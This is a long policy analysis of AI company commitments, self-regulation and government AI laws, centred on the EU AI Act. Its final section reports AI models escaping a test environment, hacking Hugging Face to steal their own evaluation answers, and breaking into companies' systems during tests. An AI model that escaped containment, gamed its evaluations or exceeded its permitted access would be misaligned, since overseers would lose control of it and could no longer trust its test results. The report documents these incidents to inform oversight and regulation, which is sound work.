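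Businesses that only use AI also benefit from documentation and from tests that they couldn't carry out themselves. This fits the 2020 consultation, in which smaller companies were more likely than large ones to want clearer liability for defective AI. But they also have their own duties under the AI Act when they use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, and they lose out if developers withhold models from Europe. In its statement, quoted by TipRanks, Meta cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Siemens and BNP, called on the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Most of these companies use AI more than they develop it. Their request for a pause is good evidence that they disliked the timetable, but it doesn't show that they objected to safety tests for their suppliers.

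A rule requiring outside tests before release would affect AI companies differently. An established laboratory can pay for the tests but dislikes the delay. A start-up buying the model gets a safer component, perhaps at a higher price. An open-weight developer faces a more difficult decision than either, because it can't recall the model if a test finds a problem after release.

### From licences to voluntary accords

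In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw those licences. Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models the same month. IBM disagreed, saying at the Senate hearing that governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

Two years later Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI's more recent proposals focus on company-written frameworks, testing and disclosure. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) endorses the EU's code and says rules must be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and adaptable. Anthropic's announcement likewise emphasised transparency while preserving "private sector agility". Under this approach a regulator can examine a company's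 reasoning and punish violations, but the company doesn't normally need permission before release.

The White House accord required less of companies. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the one-page text, which sets no penalties or timeline. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord focuses on independent audits and strong internal controls. Many civil society groups also called for audits, but wanted them to be compulsory. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the pledge has no legal force, whereas the same companies can face large fines in the EU.

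Meta's choices are consistent with a preference for unenforceable promises. It refused to sign the EU's voluntary code, which regulators use to judge compliance with a law, then led the drafting of an accord that has no such link to a law. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start and not "the only thing that we will ever do". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although their leaders attended the lunch at which the other executives agreed the text. Both had already signed the more demanding EU code, so their decision is not evidence that they wanted less oversight.

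In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which promises mechanisms for shutting AI systems down (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that it lacks strong enforcement. So the leading developers still have some interest in safety rules, but since 2023 they have moved away from asking governments for permission and towards commitments that they can largely carry out themselves.

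Companies may have stopped calling for licensing because they learned more about what it would cost them, or because they became more worried about Chinese competitors. The Trump administration also made licensing unlikely, so campaigning for it would have gained them little. A less charitable explanation is that calling for licensing in 2023 carried little risk, because Congress was not about to act. Public statements don't show which of these reasons mattered most.

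### Do large firms welcome regulation because it burdens rivals?

The suspicion that large AI companies accept rules to keep out smaller competitors is reasonable in principle, and it also underlies the worry about regulatory capture. But if that were their main motive, we would expect them to be the keenest on new laws and to oppose exemptions for small companies.

Much of the evidence contradicts the view that large AI companies support regulation to hold back smaller rivals. In the EU's 2020 consultation, large companies were much less likely than smaller ones to see a need for new AI legislation, and businesses wanted laxer rules where the AI industry was stronger. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal applied to models above a capability threshold, and OpenAI has since argued for simpler rules for start-ups. Google complained about the EU's code but signed it, while Meta, one of the richest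 companies in the world, refused to sign.

Support for exemptions is not decisive, however, because OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep costs down for start-ups, many of which are its customers. Its closest rivals are other companies training very large models, and an exemption for small firms doesn't help them. A weaker version of the claim therefore seems more plausible: companies more readily accept rules that resemble their existing practices, and such rules cost newcomers more. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before the EU's code required one, while a new competitor would need to write a framework, hire evaluators and improve its security.

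That would give established developers an advantage even if they supported the rule purely for safety reasons. The advantage doesn't make the rule a bad one, since a new competitor's model may be just as dangerous as theirs. Newcomers also don't always resist such rules. xAI was founded in 2023, later than OpenAI and Anthropic, and it signed only the safety chapter of the Code.

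## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have kept many of their voluntary commitments at least in part, and have generally done best on those that are easy to keep or visible to outsiders. Four of the leading developers have weakened their most demanding commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model that they could not make safe enough.

### What did they promise?

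In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to:

- test models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and each other
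- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people to recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish their models' capabilities, limits and test results
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

These commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, and companies intended to follow them until regulations dealt with the same issues. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether they did.

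Companies promised more in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, first made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises the text, which 20 companies eventually signed. Each had to assess its models' risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below the thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the summit appointed nobody to judge whether a model had exceeded them.

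*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul promise drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. A typical framework requires a developer to strengthen safeguards against misuse and theft before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. For most of the period covered here, companies checked their own compliance. Under the EU's code and California's SB 53, regulators have begun to examine how developers apply their frameworks.

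### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to measure compliance, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

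| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

(The researchers give Adobe 37% at one point, but their averages are correct only if it scored 50%.)

Companies scored 53% on average, with large differences between commitments. They averaged 92% on identifying AI-generated audio and images. Many made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label, but the eight that did averaged 84%. The average was 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and only 17% for protecting model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. (The results also include a figure of 22.9% for weights, but the individual scores fit 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public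 information with the government.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A developer could have guarded its weights well and scored zero because it didn't disclose how. It might have had a good reason not to, since describing the defences can help someone steal the weights. The 17% figure is therefore good evidence that the public couldn't tell whether companies had neglected security, but only weak evidence that they had.

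A score of 1 is also weak evidence that a company kept a commitment. The White House's wording was often vague, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. For example, Meta earned the point on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The two people who scored each indicator initially agreed on only 76% of the 480 judgements.

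The scores also do not measure whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before July 2023, or compare the signatories with similar companies that never signed.

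### Publishing a policy and following it

The promise to publish a framework is one of the easiest to check. By November 2025, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published one. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still hadn't by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Many of the companies that had published a framework still had wide discretion over how to follow it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, based partly on risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they concede may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. For example, if a company promises to take "appropriate" precautions and it alone decides what is appropriate,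 it can hardly break that promise.

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and more recent. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

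| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

These grades reflect how safe the experts thought a company's practices were, not how many promises it had kept. DeepSeek scored badly partly because it had published no framework, but it had never signed the Seoul commitments. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. The institute relied mainly on public documents and had to assume that companies' reports were true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in both studies, but both reward openness, so their agreement is weaker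 evidence for that ranking than it seems.

The reviewers did find some problems with how the frameworks work in practice. They saw no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal safety advisers, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Neither practice necessarily violates the company's own policy, because a company can follow its framework and still take risks that the framework doesn't rule out.

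There is much less evidence on whether companies do what their frameworks require. Some of the best comes from Anthropic, which reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in October 2024. It admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting them. Outsiders would probably not have learned of them otherwise, and a company that reports no lapses may not have looked for any.

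Anthropic also introduced its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in May 2025, as the RSP required for more capable models. To comply, it developed software that blocks requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. So at least one voluntary policy probably made a company do work it would otherwise have done later or less thoroughly. But Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard the same month. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to be able to stop, and the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but an employee stealing a model's weights is a realistic threat, and the company relaxed the standard just as it began to apply.

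### How companies weakened the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, made an unusually strong commitment, saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this requirement in February 2026.

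The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic moved some measures to the recommendations, including RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard for protecting model weights, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre. GovAI adds that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. An April 2026 revision clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

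In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

1. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't show that they were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials ended only after more powerful models had appeared.
2. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, so it could not count on them to impose the same safeguards on everyone.
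3. No company could meet some of the later requirements alone. RAND had described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

The first reason is true of much AI testing, but it supports caution at least as much as flexibility. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The third reason is harder to reconcile with the original promise, because a company that cannot build the necessary safeguards is in exactly the situation for which it promised to pause.

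Anthropic's best argument is that if it stopped and less careful companies continued, they would build the most capable models, and Anthropic would have less money and influence with which to improve the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This argument may be right, but it depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer overall. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that it does, and outsiders can't easily test this.

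People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the policy's rewrite points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise it and had specifically warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The employee also accepts that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that the policy had clearly been presented as unconditional. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

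Anthropic probably did not violate the original text of its commitment, since it changed the rule before doing anything the rule forbade. But a promise to pause is valuable only if it still holds when pausing becomes expensive. Anyone who joined the company, invested in it or opposed a stricter law because of that promise got less than they had reason to expect.

Anthropic replaced it with softer commitments. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals, and grades its own progress on those goals. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug-bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. A public deadline can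 evidently motivate a company even without a penalty, at least when the company wants to do the work anyway.

The risk reports are harder to evaluate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes changes to two thresholds since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the changes lets critics compare versions, but repeated revisions make it hard to hold the company to any one version. METR, an independent evaluator, later concluded that the August report understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

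OpenAI made its safeguards depend on what competitors do before Anthropic did. It revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. The institute's reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had retreated from its own. One reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", but OpenAI's change came ten months before Anthropic's.

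### Restraint that no promise required

Companies have also shown restraint when no law required it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, by testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography securing the internet has mathematical flaws. In a joint statement that December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

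This is roughly what the 2023 White House commitments on sharing information and security asked for, and academic researchers would normally want to publish such a discovery. But withholding it required relatively little sacrifice from the companies. They didn't withdraw a product or stop the research, which they justified as a way to give defenders more time. They also rely on the same cryptography and were hurrying to replace it in their own systems. Nobody outside the companies and the government can check how tightly they have restricted access.

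Some commitments are more expensive to keep because they require a company to limit its product. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest capabilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had allowed it to continue developing a model only if safeguards reduced the risk below "critical". Restricting access may well have reduced the risk enough, but OpenAI made that judgement itself.

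Anthropic went further in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as reported by Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also delayed training, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Nine months earlier, in February, Anthropic had removed its promise to pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to keep releasing products and to look responsible.

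Anthropic's pause is good evidence that its leaders take the risks seriously, but it gives others little assurance about the future, because a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept that company discretion isn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for legislation on risk assessments, audits and the pace of development, but rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable.

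### Why a promise that both companies want to keep can fail

Suppose companies A and B have each promised not to release a powerful model until they have finished its safeguards. The table gives invented payoffs, which include everything a company cares about, such as profit, reputation and avoiding a disaster.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
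| **A breaks it** | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Each company does best when both keep the promise. If A is sure B will keep it, A will too, because A gets 10 by waiting and 7 by releasing early. But if A expects B to release early, A will do the same, because it gets 4 by releasing early and nothing by waiting.

Let *p* be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will keep the promise. A expects 10*p* from keeping its own promise, and 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from breaking it. Keeping it is better only if:

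10*p* > 3*p* + 4, so *p* > 4/7, or about 57%

If A thinks there's a 50% chance that B will keep its promise, A expects a payoff of 5 from waiting and 5.5 from releasing early, so it breaks a promise it wanted to keep. B can reason the same way, and may trust A less because it knows A doubts B.

Publicity raises *p* if it lets each company see that the other is still waiting. It can also lead customers and staff to leave a company that breaks the promise. If that lowers the company's payoff by 2, A will keep the promise whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. Amodei claims that this pressure is strong in AI. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Such pressure would help explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within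 months of Anthropic's.

A penalty can remove A's need to trust B. If A is certain to be fined 5 for breaking the promise, breaking it leaves A with 2 if B keeps the promise and −1 if B doesn't, so A should keep it whatever B does. If a regulator catches only one breach in four, the fine has to be 20 to have the same effect.

Now suppose that being the only one to release early is worth 12 instead of 7, perhaps because the first company wins most of the customers. Each company then does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, and both end up with 4 instead of 10. Repeated dealings can still save the promise. Imagine that the companies face this choice with every new model, and that each would respond to a breach by never waiting again. Breaking the promise gains A 2 now but costs it 6 in every later round. If A values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, it keeps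 the promise when:

2 < 6*d*/(1 − *d*), so *d* > 1/4

If B doesn't discover the breach until a round later, A gains twice before the losses start, and *d* has to be above 1/2. Slow detection therefore makes cooperation harder. The belief that the next model might bring a decisive lead also makes it harder, because later rounds then matter little.

The numbers are made up, so they can't show which version of the game AI companies are playing. But conditional promises are a sensible response to either version. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all expressed support for slowing or pausing development if competitors in several countries did the same under verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute notes that they left open what would trigger a pause and who would judge it. Until this is settled, no company can tell whether the others have met the condition,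 and each can continue without technically breaking its promise.

The White House accord of September 2026 addresses part of this problem, since the audits it calls for could help companies trust each other if they saw the results. The accord has no penalties, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

### Chemicals and nuclear power

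Two older American industries tried self-regulation after disasters, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution, accidents and contact with the public. For its first decade, the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association didn't expel members for failing to comply.

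Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Companies with worse records were more likely to take part, and members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. Membership may have given companies an unearned good reputation, which reduced the pressure on them to improve.

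The same two researchers also found, in separate work, that Responsible Care reduced accidents. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms neighbours. If so, self-regulation works better for AI risks that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model, than for those that mainly hurt other people. In the 2000s the association began to require certification by outside auditors.

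The nuclear industry was stricter from early on. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. As Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other operators, to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and presents the grades to the assembled chief executives, which embarrasses the heads of badly run plants in front of their peers. Insurers also consider INPO's assessments.

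Even this didn't always work without the government. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was at fault, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees's title refers to operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could destroy the industry.

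American plants became much more reliable over the following years, but the regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to INPO. INPO's visits also failed to uncover a large hole that acid had eaten in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in 2026 |
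|---|---|---|---|
| One company's disaster would hurt the rest | To some extent | Yes | Probably |
| All the important companies take part | No | Yes | No |
| Experts inspect every member by the same standard | No | Yes | No |
| Failure has consequences | Rarely | Yes | In some places |
| Members compete for the same customers | Often | Rarely, in its early years | Yes |

Frontier AI shares the first of the conditions that helped INPO, since a catastrophe involving one company's model would probably bring severe restrictions on all of them. There are also few enough frontier developers for their chief executives to meet together, as they did at the White House. The EU, California and Illinois can punish some failures, but none of them yet has a power over AI comparable to the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant.

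The biggest difference between the nuclear and AI industries is competition. When INPO began, most nuclear operators had regional monopolies, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers. An AI developer that admits a weakness or delays a model may lose business to a rival within weeks, and some of its rivals are in China, outside any American association. Anthropic has invited outside evaluators to work inside the company with access like an employee's. This resembles an INPO inspection more than publishing a framework does, but the evaluators can't see whether OpenAI or xAI is taking the same risks, while an INPO team can compare a plant with every other American plant.

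## Why do some governments pass AI laws while others rely on guidance?

The EU, South Korea and China have binding rules specifically for AI. Japan, the United Kingdom, India and Singapore rely mainly on guidance and on general laws, such as those on privacy and product safety. Governments in both groups say they want economic growth and public trust. They differ more over whether a new law would help and how much harm might occur while they wait to pass one.

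| Government | Main instrument | Penalties | Reasons it emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act (2024) | Large fines | Safety, rights, a single market |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Small fines | Trust, dignity, competitiveness |
| China | Measures on generative AI (2023) and other targeted rules | Suspension of a service, and penalties under other laws | National security, social stability, development |
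| Japan | AI Promotion Act (2025) | None | Growth, public anxiety about AI |
| United Kingdom | Principles for existing regulators (2023) | Only under existing laws | Innovation, flexibility |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Only under existing laws | Growth, inclusion |
| Singapore | Model governance frameworks (since 2019) | Only under existing laws | Trust, learning from industry |

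### The reasons governments give

The EU legislated partly because its member states could each have passed their own AI law, leaving companies with up to 27 sets of rules, a risk most countries don't face. The AI Act's aims therefore include a well-functioning single market as well as a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, as restated in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, argues that the Act gives "innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

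South Korea's law resembles the EU's in form but has much weaker penalties. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI, and "high-impact" systems, in areas such as healthcare and hiring, need human oversight. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce the risks. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about €18,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law's stated aims are to protect people's rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, and many of its provisions support the AI industry.

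China's rules are also meant to protect the state's control over information. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. These checks make China stricter than the EU about releasing a chatbot, mostly for political reasons. China's experience suggests that a country can regulate AI heavily and still have a competitive industry. It is much weaker evidence about rules on dangerous capabilities, since the measures don't apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in mainland China.

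Japan has also passed an AI law, but nobody can be fined under it, so it isn't binding in the sense used here. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate and issue advice when AI has infringed people's rights. When it proposed the law, the government said that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many Japanese people were anxious about the technology. It expected existing criminal law and sector-specific rules to deal with most serious misuse.

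In a 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, to apply five common principles to AI. It argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to technical change. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the start of 2026. The UK's continued reliance on guidance may therefore reflect competing priorities as well as a preference for guidance over law.

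India's guidelines of November 2025 concluded that existing laws could handle many AI risks and that a separate law was not yet necessary. One of their principles is "innovation over restraint". Singapore has published a series of frameworks since 2019, along with software that companies can use to test their own systems. Its officials have said they want to learn from industry before deciding whether to regulate further. Both countries still legislate on particular harms. Singapore banned deepfakes of election candidates in 2024, and India made labels on AI-generated media compulsory in February 2026.

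The size of a country's AI industry doesn't fully explain whether its government passes AI laws. A government loses less by regulating foreign companies, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* points out that most of the companies the EU will police are not European. But China regulates its many leading developers, while India has few and mostly doesn't regulate them. Administrative capacity probably matters too. A country with few technical specialists may prefer to publish advice that companies can apply themselves, and one with strong existing regulators may see less need for a new regulator.

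### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. Under European Commission guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider must document how the model works, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

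Providers of models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it or learning that they will. They must evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for one above the threshold, and the Commission can designate an unusually capable smaller model as posing systemic risk.

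Someone who modifies a model normally counts as a provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that the original training required. If the original used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would need more than 10²⁵. Most businesses that adapt a model therefore avoid a provider's obligations, but a modification that uses little computing power can still remove safeguards. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

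Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in roughly this order:

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, with help from independent experts, and request access to it, including to source code.
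3. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine the provider.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *Article 101* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 also applies the 3% limit to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for those breaches. The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

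Lawyers disagree about how powerful the third step is. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. The European Commission's *Article 93* expressly allows it to request a restriction, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider refuses. Scannell is right, though, that the main sanction is financial. A withdrawal would also have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

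The Commission can also settle a case without a fine. If a company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. That could improve safety faster than years of litigation would, if the commitments are specific enough to check.

### Why the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but those for high-risk systems did not. Businesses asked the EU to "stop the clock" in 2025, and France and Germany backed them that November by calling for a 12-month delay. The next day, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

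The final text moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed the date for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. These fixed dates are easier to plan for than those in the original proposal, which depended partly on when technical standards were ready.

The European Union justified the delay mainly on the grounds that the standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready and some countries had not set up the necessary authorities. Ireland's president, for example, signed the law creating a national AI office only on 21 July 2026 (Department of Enterprise, 2026), less than two weeks before enforcement of other parts of the Act began.

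This is a reasonable argument for postponing duties that depend on missing standards, but it's less reassuring as a precedent because the companies that must comply also help write standards and can benefit from delays. People rejected by faulty hiring software must also wait another 16 months for the Act's protections, although discrimination and data protection law still apply.

More than 120 civil society organisations opposed the wider package of digital amendments because they saw it as a threat to fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported some simplification but objected to ending the registration of certain systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk. The final law kept the registration but simplified it. It also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must now support "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

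Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that other disagreements, over products already covered by safety law, delayed a deal expected in April 2026. The final text moved machinery out of most of the AI Act and into the machinery safety regulation, which the Commission must update with equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records 423 votes in favour of the amendments, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

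The amendments tightened some rules and loosened others. They banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intends this or has not taken reasonable precautions against it. They also extended some concessions for small companies to medium-sized companies that had grown too large to qualify.

A less noticed provision may matter more than the new dates. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules begin can generally keep selling the same type afterwards, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A supplier of hiring software therefore has an incentive to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements.

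Supporters of lighter regulation were also dissatisfied. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", because companies will eventually face much the same requirements. If Raposo is right, the EU has prolonged businesses' uncertainty without greatly reducing their costs.

### The first enforcement test

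In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Next Web reported that the models were stealing the answers to their own evaluation. Days later, Anthropic said its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Officials told Reuters that both companies informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, criticised Europe's public silence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

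Once its powers began, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, a spokesman told MLex. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews' reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. The AI Office then sent formal requests, which carry the threat of a fine. This is some of the best evidence so far that binding powers add something to voluntary cooperation, although the public can't see whether the replies were fuller.

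On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not fined anyone or announced a finding against either company.

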